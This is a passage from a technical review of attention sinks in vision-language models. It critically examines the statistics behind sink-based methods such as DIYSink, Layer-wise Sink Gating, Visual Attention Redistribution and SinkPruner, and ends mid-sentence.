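In this example, the setting meant to suppress the encoder sink gives it about 50 times as much attention as before. The setting meant to favour it sends nearly all the attention to the ordinary tokens. In a head where the image tokens have positive scores, the effects would be reversed. A single layer can contain heads of both kinds, so the value of $\rho$ doesn't reliably show whether the sinks gained or lost attention. Kang and colleagues' mask doesn't have this problem, and Zhang and colleagues' key edit largely avoids it.

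The sweep never includes the unmodified model, which has a coefficient of 1 for every token, because $\rho$ and $1-\rho$ can't both be 1. Even $\rho = 0.5$, which treats all image tokens alike, halves their scores and changes the balance between image and text. In the table, this raises the image's share of attention from 16% to 80%. A change in accuracy may therefore have nothing to do with sinks.

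### What the sweep found

Choi and colleagues tested each version on CVBench and MMStar. CVBench covers counting, spatial relations, depth and distance. MMStar, from *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, has 250 questions in each of six categories. Its developers removed questions that several language models could answer without the image, so guessing from the text is less of a problem than in MathVista.

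The table gives the largest gain in each category across all layers except layer 2, which Choi and colleagues left out of this comparison. They number the layers from 0 to 31.

| MMStar category | Random guessing | Unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B | Largest gain, in points | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse perception | 23.7 | 63.9 | None | None |
| Fine-grained perception | 24.5 | 24.7 | 6.49 | 4 |
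| Reasoning about objects | 25.3 | 39.3 | 5.94 | 10 |
| Logical reasoning | 24.3 | 27.7 | 7.07 | 4 |
| Science and technology | 24.8 | 17.2 | 12.02 | 6 |
| Mathematics | 25.1 | 26.9 | 3.11 | 19 |

Fine-grained perception, which covers the attributes, location and number of objects, improved in every block of four layers. Coarse perception, which covers an image's style, scene and emotion, fell at every setting, by up to 4.27 points even at a block's best setting. Strengthening the sinks improved logical reasoning in early layers and worsened it in late ones, around layers 22 to 26. Choi and colleagues conclude that the right amount of attention to sinks depends on the task and the layer.

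The pattern may have a simpler explanation. The unmodified model scores close to chance on fine-grained perception, logical reasoning and mathematics, and below chance on science and technology. When a model is already guessing, a change can't lower its score much and may raise it by luck. The largest gain, 12 points in science and technology, takes the model from below chance to about four points above it. The model does well only on coarse perception, where every change lowers its score.

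Choosing the best setting by its score on the test questions also inflates the gains. Suppose a setting has no real effect on accuracy but flips 25 of the 250 answers between right and wrong, with either direction equally likely. The standard deviation of the net change is then five questions, or 2 points. The best of 11 independent settings like this would gain about 3.2 points on average, and the best of 352 would gain nearly 6.

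The inflation is probably smaller in practice, because neighbouring settings give similar scores. In 73% of layer-task combinations, the best and second-best settings differ by less than half a point, or about one question in 250. Choi and colleagues describe the best-of-11 result as an upper bound, and a gate they trained without the test answers gained much less. Choosing the setting on half of the questions and measuring the gain on the other half would give a fairer estimate.

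However, choosing the best of the 11 settings can't explain the losses. If every setting were harmless, the best one would usually beat the unmodified model by luck. On coarse perception it didn't do so in any layer, so the disturbance must do harm.

At $\rho = 0$, only the sinks' keys change, because all other image tokens keep a coefficient of 1. Coarse perception falls even at this setting, which hints that sinks matter for gist questions. But the size of the drop is unknown, and the scaling may have increased attention to the sinks instead of reducing it. Applying the same scaling to a few random ordinary tokens would show whether the harm is specific to sinks.

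The team also tried giving language-model sinks their own coefficient, separate from the one for ordinary tokens. This added only 0.195 points on average, even though they again chose the best setting after seeing the results. Controlling the two kinds of sink separately therefore seems to help little.

LLaVA-OneVision-7B is a better model for this experiment because it scores 61.9% on MMStar and is well above chance in every category. Choi and colleagues repeated the sweep on seven of its 28 layers. In each layer, the best of the 11 settings improved six to eight of the ten categories in MMStar and CVBench. If the settings had no effect, choosing the best of 11 would still produce a gain in nearly all ten categories by chance. The two to four categories without a gain are therefore stronger evidence that the scaling affects the model than the gains are.

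## Methods that use the sinks to improve answers

Three teams have used their findings about sinks to design methods to improve a VLM's answers. Luo and colleagues proposed two methods that give encoder sinks more influence. Choi and colleagues proposed one that raises or lowers the influence of these sinks for each question, and Kang and colleagues proposed one that moves attention away from sinks. All four methods are reported to raise scores. If giving sinks more influence helps because of what they contain, that would provide a kind of evidence that deletion experiments can't. But many of the gains are so small that chance could explain them, and some of the larger ones have other likely causes.

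| Method | What it changes | Sinks it selects | What it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink-to-the-front | The order of the image tokens | Encoder sinks | Nothing |
| DIYSink | The projector and the choice of image tokens | Encoder sinks | Two projectors and the language model |
| Layer-wise Sink Gating | The keys of image tokens in a few layers | Encoder sinks | About 262,000 parameters per layer |
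| Visual Attention Redistribution | Attention weights in selected heads | Language-model sinks and text sinks | Nothing |

### Sink-to-the-front

Because of the language model's causal mask, the first 299 image tokens can't take any information from an encoder sink that comes 300th. Sink-to-the-front removes this limit in two steps:

1. Find the encoder sinks by their norms. The cutoff can be fixed for each encoder, or the method can sort the norms and cut at the last drop of more than about 10% among the top-ranked tokens.
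2. Move these tokens to the start of the image sequence, before the projector, and let each keep its original position embedding.

The method needs no training and adds almost no computation. It changes which image tokens can attend to which others. Text tokens could already attend to every image token, so the method doesn't directly improve their access to the sinks. As a side effect, the sinks can no longer attend to ordinary image tokens that used to come before them. In VLMs whose position embeddings encode relative distance, the method also lets a token attend to one with a later position, which never happened in training.

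Luo and colleagues first tested four VLMs and added Gemma3 and Meteor for the ICLR version. The averages below are recomputed from the scores on GQA, ScienceQA, TextVQA and MMMU. MME is scored out of 2,800, with up to 200 points in each of 14 categories.

| VLM | Average of four benchmarks | Change on MME | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-4B | 70.49 → 70.51 | +19.17 | 62.9 → 63.3 |
| Phi-3.5-V | 65.79 → 65.71 | +3.37 | 43.1 → 43.5 |
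| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 61.35 → 61.56 | −0.94 | 37.2 → 37.7 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 61.68 → 61.74 | +30.28 | 49.4 → 51.2 |
| Gemma3-12B | 61.26 → 61.55 | +33.81 | 40.8 → 41.0 |
| Meteor | 65.71 → 65.85 | +9.72 | 52.8 → 53.0 |

Both versions of the paper print 65.29 as the baseline average for Phi-3.5-V, which makes the method look 0.42 points better. The four scores average 65.79, so the method is 0.08 points below the baseline. Both printed averages for InternVL2.5-4B are about half a point too high, but the difference between them is right.

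The team also tried moving the sinks to the end of the image sequence. InternVL2.5-4B's MathVista score fell from 62.9% to 60.2% with the sinks at the end and rose to 63.3% with them at the front. Phi-3.5-V's score rose in both cases, to 43.3% and 43.5%. Token order therefore makes some difference, at least in InternVL2.5-4B. But the team didn't try moving a few ordinary background tokens to the front, so the comparison can't show whether the improvement depends on the moved tokens being sinks.

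### How much of this could be chance

MathVista's test set has 1,000 questions, so Molmo's gain of 1.8 points is 18 questions. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.494 \times 0.506}{1000}} \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

The largest MathVista gain in the table is therefore about one standard error. The other five are between two and five questions.

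This calculation is too strict in one respect. Both versions of a model answer the same questions, so only the answers that change matter. If *b* answers go from wrong to right and *c* go from right to wrong, McNemar's test compares the net gain with the amount of change:

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

A net gain of 18 questions would be unlikely by chance if only 60 answers changed (*z* = 2.3), but not if 200 changed (*z* = 1.3).

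Luo and colleagues ran this test on MME and MathVista together for the first four VLMs. The *p*-values were 0.005 for Molmo, 0.044 for InternVL, 0.049 for Phi-3.5-V and 0.39 for DeepSeek-VL. A common correction for running four tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, which only Molmo's result meets. They left out the other four benchmarks, reasoning that these mostly contain local questions, which the method isn't expected to help.

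With sink-to-the-front, the largest change in number of questions was on TextVQA, where Phi-3.5-V lost 1.19 points, or about 60 of 5,000 questions, and Molmo lost 0.84 points, or about 42. But MathVista scores improved for all six VLMs, which would happen only once in 64 times if each result were a coin toss. Sink-to-the-front may well have a real effect on MathVista, but probably a very small one.

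The scores for single categories are even less reliable. MathVista's logic category has 37 questions, so a rise from 13.51% to 16.22% is one more correct answer. With sink-to-the-front, Molmo answers two more logic questions correctly and Gemma3 answers two fewer. The scores in MME's code-reasoning category are consistent with 40 questions about 20 images, two per image. One more correct answer can add 7.5 points, 2.5 for the question and 5 if the other question about the same image is also correct. The 15-point gain in Phi-3.5-V could therefore come from two more correct answers.

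### DIYSink: two projectors

DIYSink goes further and retrains the VLM. Its starting point is that encoder sinks look so different from other tokens that a single projector may handle both badly. Training has two stages, as in LLaVA:

1. Train one projector on the sinks alone and another on the remaining tokens alone. In each case, the language model has to produce the right text from only that kind of token.
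2. Train both projectors and the language model together on questions and answers. The model receives the projected sinks at the front of the image sequence, with constant vectors filling the places they came from.

If $V_{\text{sink}}$ and $V_{\text{rest}}$ are the two groups of encoder vectors, the language model receives

$$\left[\, f_{\text{sink}}(V_{\text{sink}});\; f_{\text{rest}}(V_{\text{rest}}) \,\right]$$

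where $f_{\text{sink}}$ and $f_{\text{rest}}$ are the two projectors. The second projector adds about 0.2% to the parameters of TinyLLaVA-0.5B, and training takes 12.8 hours instead of 11.7 on four GPUs.

### DIYSink: choosing the tokens

The trained model can then use one of two methods to decide how much weight to give each group. In chain-of-thought routing, the VLM first decides whether the image is simple and symbolic or a photograph, and whether the question needs an overall view or a local detail. If the image is simple and the question needs an overall view, the model keeps only the sinks. If the image is a photograph and the question needs a local detail, it keeps only the other tokens. Otherwise, it keeps both.

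The second method replaces this choice with two learned weights. A frozen sentence encoder turns the question into a vector *q*, and a small network *R* computes the weights from it:

$$[w_{\text{sink}}, w_{\text{rest}}] = R(q), \qquad \text{input} = \left[\, w_{\text{sink}} f_{\text{sink}}(V_{\text{sink}});\; w_{\text{rest}} f_{\text{rest}}(V_{\text{rest}}) \,\right]$$

Luo and colleagues trained *R* on only 120 examples for the smaller VLMs and 240 for LLaVA-7B, and froze everything else. The network doesn't take the image as input, so it can't adjust for the image's complexity, although the team's hypothesis is partly about complexity. For LLaVA-7B, the average weights on geometry questions were 1.50 for sinks and 0.50 for other tokens, compared with 0.81 and 1.19 on questions about film posters.

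Routing is the slower method. On TinyLLaVA-0.5B, it raises the time per question from 0.093 to 0.252 seconds, compared with 0.106 for the learned weights. (The paper's text gives the extra time for routing as 1.6 seconds, but its table shows 0.16.)

The results below again use recomputed averages. "Two projectors only" means that the model always uses all the tokens with equal weight.

| VLM | Benchmark | Baseline | Two projectors only | With routing | With learned weights |
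|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaVA-0.5B (Qwen2) | Average of four | 48.3 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 49.1 |
| | MathVista | 24.3 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| TinyLLaVA-3B (Phi-2) | Average of four | 48.6 | 53.3 | 52.2 | 54.3 |
| | MathVista | 25.9 | 28.4 | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| TinyLLaVA-3B (Qwen2.5) | Average of four | 58.8 | Not reported | 59.3 | 59.9 |
| | MathVista | 30.4 | Not reported | 33.4 | 33.1 |
| LLaVA-7B | Average of four | 56.5 | Not reported | 56.8 | 56.6 |
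| | MathVista | 26.0 | Not reported | 26.4 | 26.6 |

For the Qwen2.5 model, the paper's printed averages of 70.22, 70.98 and 71.65 don't match its own scores. Those scores give gains of 0.5 and 1.1 points, not the 0.76 and 1.43 implied by the printed averages.

Where the table allows a comparison, the second projector accounts for most of the improvement. Routing, which chooses between the tokens, adds little and sometimes lowers scores. In the Phi-2 model, routing scores lower than the two projectors alone on both measures, with MME falling from 1,679 to 1,523.

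LLaVA-7B gains almost nothing, with a *p*-value of 0.14 over all the benchmarks. On geometry, the two-projector version scored 28.87% when it received only the sinks. With the learned weights, which strongly favour the sinks on this task, it scored 18.83%, slightly below the original model's 20.92%. LLaVA-7B's best-known gain is 15 points on MME code reasoning, but its resulting score of 57.5 is still below chance, and the two projectors alone reach 55.

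### A baseline that is too low

The largest gains in the table are for the VLM built on Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model. In *TinyLLaVA Factory*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained the same combination of SigLIP and Phi-2 on the LLaVA-1.5 data and got much higher scores.

| Benchmark | Jia and colleagues, ordinary projector | DIYSink's baseline | DIYSink with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
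| GQA | 61.6 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| ScienceQA | 71.9 | 68.5 | 70.5 |
| TextVQA | 57.4 | 41.2 | 50.8 |
| MMMU | 38.2 | 33.5 | 36.3 |
| Average | 57.3 | 48.6 | 54.3 |

The ordinary VLM beats DIYSink on all four benchmarks, so DIYSink's 5.8-point average gain recovers only part of the performance the baseline had lost. The baseline probably scored lower because something went wrong in its training.

DIYSink's other baselines look sound. They average 58.8 for the Qwen2.5 model and 48.3 for the Qwen2 model, close to the scores listed on Hugging Face's *TinyLLaVA Qwen2.5 3B SigLIP* model page, which average 58.7 and 47.7.

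Comparing sinks at the front of the image sequence with sinks at the end also points to a training problem. With two projectors, the Phi-2 model scored 49.8% on GQA with the sinks at the end and 60.0% with them at the front. In TinyLLaVA-0.5B, the front version scored only 1.4 points higher. It is hard to see why the position of a few tokens should matter so much more in one model. More likely, training with Phi-2 sometimes went badly in this set-up, and the front version was a run that went well.

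McNemar's test can't detect this problem. DIYSink's *p*-value for the Phi-2 model is 0.0001, but the test only measures whether two particular trained models differ by more than chance, not whether another run of the same baseline would have done as well. Checking that would require training each version several times. Until someone does, the best result for DIYSink is the 3-point MathVista gain in the Qwen2.5 model, about two standard errors, because that model's baseline agrees with published scores.

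### Why weighting tokens at the projector is a blunt tool

Choi and colleagues object that DIYSink's learned weights can't control attention well. The weights only change the length of the projected vectors, and each layer's normalisation cancels such changes before the layer computes attention. In the first layer, a sink therefore receives the same attention whether its weight is 0.5 or 1.5.

The cancellation is only partial, because each layer's update changes the direction of a longer vector less. So the weights mainly control how easily the early layers can change a token. Any effect on attention comes later and indirectly, and a higher weight doesn't necessarily mean more attention.

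### Layer-wise Sink Gating

Choi and colleagues' own method, Layer-wise Sink Gating, avoids the problem by scaling the keys after normalisation. It replaces the fixed coefficients of their layer sweep with coefficients that depend on the input. For a given layer:

1. Take the hidden state of the last input token, $h_{\text{last}}$, as it leaves the previous layer. By then it may contain information from both the image and the question.
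2. Pass it through a small network *g*, which reduces 4,096 numbers to 64 and then to two.
3. Apply a softmax to get two coefficients that add up to one.
4. Multiply the keys of the encoder sinks by the first coefficient and the keys of all other image tokens by the second.

$$(\rho_{\text{sink}}, \rho_{\text{rest}}) = \text{softmax}\left(g(h_{\text{last}})\right), \qquad \tilde{k}_j = \begin{cases} \rho_{\text{sink}}\, k_j & \text{if } j \text{ is an encoder sink} \\ \rho_{\text{rest}}\, k_j & \text{if } j \text{ is another image token} \end{cases}$$

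The team trained a separate gate for each of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers on 10,000 examples of ordinary question answering, keeping the rest of the model frozen. They then combined gates without further training, adding them in order of their individual gains, starting with the largest.

| Layers with a gate | Change on MMStar, in points | Change on CVBench, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.73 | +2.14 |
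| 3, 10 | +0.60 | +2.98 |
| 3, 7, 10 | +1.17 | +2.41 |
| 3, 7, 10, 19 | +0.74 | +2.47 |
| 3, 6, 7, 10, 19 | +1.55 | +3.08 |

The final version adds about 1.3 million parameters, or 0.02% of the model. It correctly answers about 23 more of MMStar's 1,500 questions and about 80 more of CVBench's 2,638.

However, the team chose the layers by their scores on MMStar and CVBench, the same benchmarks used to report the results. To estimate how much this could matter, suppose a gate changes 10% of the answers and each change is equally likely to help or hurt. The best of 32 such gates would gain about 1.7 points on MMStar and 1.3 on CVBench by chance. By this rough standard, layer 10's gain on CVBench is probably real, but its gain on MMStar could easily be luck.

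The breakdown by category also weakens the MMStar result. With the gate at layer 10, science and technology improved by 5.66 points. That alone adds 0.94 points to the average of the six categories, more than the total gain of 0.73, so the other five must have got slightly worse overall. The improved science and technology score is about 22.9%, still below the 24.8% expected from random guessing.

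The team also tested the gate on two benchmarks that it hadn't used to choose the layers. The gate at layer 10 lowered the MathVista score by 0.6 points and raised the score on OCRBench, a test of reading text, from 312 to 314. The gate at layer 19 raised MathVista by 0.1 points and OCRBench by 3 points. The team doesn't report results for the five-layer version on either benchmark.

The gate's coefficient for sinks varies with the task. At layer 10, it settled near 0.05 on CVBench's questions about counting and spatial relations, near 0.20 on those about depth and distance, and between 0.30 and 0.45 on MMStar. Choi and colleagues take low values to mean that sinks interfere with precise perception. A low value may instead mean that the model works better with its ordinary tokens intact, because the coefficients for sinks and ordinary tokens must add up to one. Both start at 0.5, which halves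 every image token's key, and the gate can restore the keys of more than 570 ordinary tokens only by lowering the coefficient for the sinks.

### Visual Attention Redistribution

Kang and colleagues instead assume that attention to sinks is wasted, and they move much of it to other image tokens. At each layer except the last, their method finds sinks by their values in the language model's sink dimensions, then selects heads and changes their attention weights.

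For each text token *i*, it first discards heads that give the image less than 0.2 of their attention. For the remaining heads, it computes the share of image attention that goes to tokens other than sinks:

$$r_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{image, not sinks}} \alpha_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in \text{image}} \alpha_{ij}}$$

It keeps the heads in which this share reaches a threshold, which is 0.8 for general benchmarks and 0.9 for those that focus on visual detail. In these heads, it takes a fraction *p* = 0.6 of the attention from every sink and divides the total, $\Omega$, among the other image tokens in proportion to the attention they already receive:

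$$\Omega = p \sum_{j \in \text{all sinks}} \alpha_{ij}, \qquad \alpha_{ij}^{\text{new}} = \alpha_{ij} + \Omega\, \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\sum_{m \in \text{image, not sinks}} \alpha_{im}}$$

The sum for $\Omega$ includes text sinks. The hypothetical head in the table passes both tests because the image receives 0.40 of its attention and 90% of that goes to non-sink tokens.

| Tokens | Attention before | Attention after |
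|---|---|---|
| Text sink | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| Other text | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Image sinks | 0.040 | 0.016 |
| Other image tokens | 0.360 | 0.684 |

The other image tokens gain 0.324, of which 0.300 comes from the text sink and only 0.024 from image sinks. The selection rule makes this likely, because a head passes only if image sinks receive at most a fifth, or a tenth, of its attention to the image. The method therefore has little to take from image sinks, and in practice it mostly moves attention from text to image.

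Visual Attention Redistribution may strengthen encoder sinks, because the sink-dimension rule tends to count them as ordinary tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The method adds attention to each token in proportion to what it already has, so an encoder sink with seven times the usual attention would receive seven times the usual addition. The method is therefore less opposed to those of Luo and colleagues than it appears.

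The method needs no training or extra inference steps, and scores rose on every benchmark for all six VLMs the team tested. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 62.0 → 63.5 | 63.3 → 64.9 | 64.5 → 64.7 | 63.2 → 63.5 |
| VizWiz (photographs by blind people) | 50.0 → 53.7 | 53.6 → 57.2 | 65.4 → 67.7 | 63.0 → 65.1 |
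| TextVQA | 58.2 → 58.6 | 61.3 → 62.1 | 84.3 → 84.9 | 77.3 → 78.0 |
| MM-Vet | 31.1 → 33.7 | 36.1 → 38.4 | 63.2 → 63.5 | 60.0 → 61.2 |
| CVBench, 2D questions | 56.8 → 57.6 | 58.2 → 59.6 | 63.5 → 63.6 | 61.8 → 62.1 |

The team tuned the method on a random 10% of the questions in some benchmarks, including TextVQA and CVBench, and then tested it on all the questions. GQA, VizWiz and MM-Vet weren't used for tuning, so they are a fairer test. On GQA, which has more than 12,000 test questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B gained 1.5 points, which is over three standard errors. Qwen2-VL and InternVL2 gained much less. MM-Vet has only 218 questions, so a gain of 2.6 points is equivalent to fewer than six questions.

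Choosing the right heads is essential. When Kang and colleagues redistributed attention in every head, LLaVA-1.5-7B stopped producing usable answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks they tried. It also matters which tokens receive the attention. The MM-Vet score was 33.7 when all of it went to image tokens and almost the same, 33.5, when image and text tokens shared it, but it fell to 26.7 when only text tokens received it.

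### Content, parameters or order

A method that treats sinks differently can raise scores even if the sinks contain nothing useful. DIYSink and Layer-wise Sink Gating both add parameters. DIYSink also reorders the tokens, and Layer-wise Sink Gating changes the balance between image and text. The teams ran some controls for the extra parameters, with mixed results.

Luo and colleagues trained a version of TinyLLaVA-0.5B with a single projector of twice the depth, this time with Qwen2.5 as the language model.

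| Version | Average of four benchmarks | MME | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 49.57 | 1,506.68 | 24.4 |
| Deeper single projector | 50.18 | 1,500.95 | 25.1 |
| DIYSink with routing | 50.02 | 1,522.45 | 26.0 |
| DIYSink with learned weights | 50.34 | 1,526.69 | 26.9 |

They conclude that the deeper projector consistently does worse than DIYSink. It does on MME and on MathVista, where it trails by 9 to 18 questions. But on the four-benchmark average, it beats the version of DIYSink with routing and achieves about four fifths of the gain of the version with learned weights.

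Choi and colleagues compared their gate with LoRA, a standard way to fine-tune a model by training small additions to its weight matrices. Both used 262,000 parameters at layer 10 and the same training data. On MMStar, LoRA gained 0.70 points and the gate gained 0.73. On CVBench, LoRA lost 5.30 points while the gate gained 2.14. Extra parameters alone could therefore explain the gate's gain on MMStar but not its gain on CVBench.

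The gate may not have to single out encoder sinks. When the team grouped tokens by language-model sinks instead, scores rose by 1.07 points on MMStar and 1.75 on CVBench. They argue that both kinds of sink give access to the same global information. But in both versions the gate also controls the keys of nearly all the ordinary tokens, which could produce similar gains whatever the sinks contain. Testing a gate with one coefficient for all image tokens, or with a few random tokens in place of the sinks, would separate these explanations.

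The teams could test whether the sinks' content matters by replacing the sinks in each method with averages over many images, which contain nothing specific to any one image. If Molmo still got its 18 extra MathVista answers with averaged sinks at the front, those answers couldn't come from a summary of the image.

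## What sinks do to attention maps, token pruning and hallucination control

An attention map colours each patch of an image according to how much attention its token receives. Researchers often read these maps as showing which parts of the image a VLM used. Other methods use the same weights to choose which part of an image to enlarge, or which tokens to delete or strengthen. Sinks can make both the maps and these methods unreliable, even when the model's answers hardly depend on the sinks, because attention weights leave out the value vectors that determine what a token passes on.

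### Encoder sinks in LLaVA-Llama-3's maps

Jiang and colleagues made attention maps for LLaVA-Llama-3-8B by averaging the attention from the answer token to each image token over all layers and heads of the language model. Bright spots appeared at the patches that had outlier norms in the vision encoder. When a test-time register took over these outliers inside the encoder, the spots vanished and the rest of the map became readable. For a question about the man closest to the camera, for example, the cleaned map showed attention on the wrong part of the image.

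The evidence from this VLM is example images without a score. For encoders on their own, the team turned the class token's attention map into an outline of the object and scored it against the true outline by intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. The register raised the average IoU from 34.7% to 40.0% in OpenCLIP, but only from 38.3% to 38.9% in DINOv2. However, the share of correctly labelled pixels in OpenCLIP fell from 76.0% to 74.2%.

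### Language-model sinks in newer VLMs

A register in the encoder replaces only the sinks that form in the encoder. Zhang and colleagues cleaned the attention maps of newer VLMs with their key edit, which stops image tokens from attracting attention through their similarity to the text sink. They used the V\* benchmark, where the box around the relevant object covers only 0.3% to 0.4% of the image tokens. The first four VLMs in the table use full attention and have strong image sinks, while the last two have weak ones.

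| VLM | Largest share of image attention held by one token | Images where the most-attended token is on the object |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25% → 4% | 0% → 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24% → 5% | 0% → 41% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34% → 5% | 0% → 72% |
| Pixtral-12B | 57% → 2% | 0% → 16% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 4% → 4% | 60% → 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 4% → 3% | 28% → 23% |

After the edit, the object ranks first because the sinks no longer outrank it, not because it gains attention. The original map therefore already contained the right location, but the sinks had higher attention values.

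The zeros in the table come from several layers taken together. In Qwen3-VL-8B's best single layer, the most-attended token in the unedited map fell on the object in 80% of images, compared with 62% in InternVL3.5-8B's best layer. Finding those layers required the boxes, which a user wouldn't normally have. No single layer worked in Pixtral-12B, because one sink at a fixed grid position receives the most attention in almost every layer.

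Heads within a layer also differ, so averaging over them mixes useful attention maps with useless ones. Some heads put about 80% of their image attention on the sinks and gave the object only a tenth of the share it would get if attention were spread evenly over the image. Heads that put less than half on the sinks gave the object 10 to 30 times that even share.

Deleting the brightest tokens from the attention map is a poor substitute for the key edit. On 100 images, Zhang and colleagues zeroed every token with more than 100 times the uniform share of attention. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the most-attended remaining token was on the object in 20% of images, compared with 45% after the key edit. In InternVL3-8B, which has hardly any sinks, the same mask lowered this figure from 62% to 50%, because most of the tokens it deleted were on the object.

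Even with the key edit, the most-attended token in late layers still falls on the image border several times more often than by chance.

### Zooming in on the most-attended region

Zhang and colleagues used the cleaned map in a method they call re-look, which gives a VLM a second, enlarged view of part of the image while it reasons. It needs no training:

1. Process the image and question once with the key edit, only to obtain the map. The model that writes the answer stays unedited.
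2. Average the question's attention to the image over two layers near the middle of the language model.
3. Find the window with the most attention, with sides a third as long as those of the image grid.
4. Let the model reason until it becomes uncertain about its next token. Then cut the window out of the original image and insert it into the reasoning as a second image.

The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities,

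$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of vocabulary entry *v*. The method inserts the crop the first time *H* exceeds 1, after at least 32 tokens of reasoning. An even choice between three tokens has an entropy of about 1.1.

The team tested ten VLMs on V\*, the two HR-Bench sets and MME-RealWorld-Lite, which has 1,919 questions about high-resolution images. Accuracy rose in 39 of the 40 model-benchmark pairs, by 4.3 points on average. That average includes twelve pairs with Gemma-4, for which the method skips the key edit and reads only layers with full attention.

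In the other 28 combinations, the team also ran the method with crops from the uncleaned map. The average gain was 4.1 points with cleaning and 2.9 without it, so zooming in accounts for about 70% of the gain and cleaning adds the other 1.2 points. When the published scores are averaged by type of VLM, this difference is larger for some types than for others.

| VLMs | Average gain, uncleaned map | Average gain, cleaned map |
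|---|---|---|
| Four with strong image sinks | +2.1 | +4.2 |
| Three with weak or no image sinks | +4.0 | +3.9 |

On V\*, the crop from Qwen3-VL-8B's uncleaned map missed the object 78% of the time, compared with 10% for the cleaned map. Yet cleaning the map corrected only seven answers and made four others wrong, a net gain of three out of 191 questions. Qwen3-VL can already process V\* images at full resolution, so an enlarged view adds little. On the larger images of HR-Bench 8K, where the first pass covers only about a third of the pixels, cleaning corrected 41 answers and made 22 wrong.

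It is unclear how much the timing matters. Six of the ten VLMs became uncertain enough to trigger the crop on more than 90% of questions in every benchmark, and the team didn't test inserting it every time or at a random step. Testing a crop from a random place would also show how much of the gain comes from simply adding a second image.

### Sinks in token pruning

Pruning methods delete image tokens to make a VLM faster. Many rank the tokens by attention. VisionZip uses the attention each patch receives from the class token in the encoder, while FastV uses attention inside the language model. Both use attention as a measure of usefulness, so they tend to keep sinks. Kim and colleagues compare FastV with DART, which ranks tokens by duplication, and DivPrune, which ranks them by diversity. These two methods should be less vulnerable to encoder sinks, because the sinks are near-copies of one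 another.

*SinkPruner* deals with encoder sinks before ranking anything:

1. Take the 1% of image tokens with the largest norms, which is six of LLaVA-1.5's 576, and average them into one token.
2. From the rest, keep the tokens that receive the most attention from the class token.
3. Add tokens that are as different as possible from those already kept.
4. In early layers of the language model, keep the tokens that receive the most attention from the text.

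With 64 tokens left, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 96.5% of its original performance, compared with 93.2% with VisionZip. With 32 left, the figures were 91.2% and 85.2%. When the team added only the high-norm filter to VisionZip, its relative score on MMBench rose from 92.9% to 94.9% with 64 tokens and from 89.2% to 91.8% with 32. The larger gain with 32 tokens makes sense, because six wasted places are 9% of 64 but 19% of 32.

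*SinkPruner* also bears on whether encoder sinks hold a useful summary. The full version's MME score matches its 64-token result, so the comparison below probably used 64 tokens.

| Treatment of high-norm tokens | MME | MMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged into one token | 1,754.1 | 61.6 |
| Dropped | 1,737.0 | 60.2 |
| Left among the candidates | 1,705.6 | 59.9 |

Dropping the sinks entirely lowers performance slightly, as expected if they hold a summary that other tokens normally duplicate. But the MME difference could amount to only three questions, and the averaged token might help just by being present.

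The method also did well on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which kept 91.8% of its performance after losing 89% of its image tokens, compared with 87.7% under VisionZip. This result is weaker evidence about sinks because Fan and colleagues found no cluster of near-identical tokens in that VLM, and a rule that takes the tokens with the top 1% of norms will select some even if none are sinks.

*LearnPruner* (Takezoe, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that sinks draw the encoder's attention away from the foreground, but that text-to-image attention in the language model's middle layers identifies useful tokens. The method therefore prunes with a trained module after the encoder and uses attention for pruning only in those middle layers.

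*CAPA* (2026) still uses attention as a criterion but also considers the size of each token's value vector. It divides the image sinks of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL into "probability dumps", which contribute little, and "structural anchors", which contribute a lot. Only the probability dumps are safe to prune. However, a large contribution does not necessarily carry image content, as with Gemma-4's sinks.

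### Two methods called SAGE

A VLM hallucinates when it describes something that isn't in the image. Two unrelated methods from 2026, both named SAGE, are meant to prevent this by changing attention, but "sink" means something different in each.

In Shukla and Kira's *SAGE* (Sink-Aware Grounded Decoding), the sinks are in the answer itself and come from a fixed list of punctuation marks and conjunctions such as "and". Whenever the model writes one, SAGE collects the nouns and adjectives since the last one and compares two maps. One shows the image attention of the punctuation mark or conjunction. The other comes from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate which image regions most affect the model's score for a word. If the maps' intersection over union (IoU) exceeds 0.5, SAGE sharpens attention to the image. Otherwise, it spreads that attention more widely.

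With this method, 21.3% of LLaVA-1.5's captions for COCO photographs mentioned an object that wasn't there, compared with 25.7% for the best of six rival methods. On Qwen2-VL-7B it came second, with 21.1% against 20.1% for the best method. Removing Grad-CAM and using only attention raised the figure for LLaVA-1.5 to 47.4%, so much of the gain comes from checking attention against Grad-CAM.

Shukla and Kira chose these moments because 88.4% of hallucinations occurred within five tokens of a listed mark or word. That figure needs a baseline, because if one such token appeared every eight tokens, 71% of the others would fall in the same window. A version that intervened every ten tokens instead provides better evidence, with a rate of 39.4%. The method is less suited to short answers, which may contain no punctuation.

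Song and Yoo's *SAGE*, short for Sink-Aware Guided Emphasis, concerns image regions that attract attention whatever the prompt. It uses a separate vision model to mark a region of interest, then changes the attention scores in one layer of the language model by adding 5 to tokens inside the region and subtracting 2 from those outside. For a token *i* inside and a token *j* outside, the ratio of attention weights becomes

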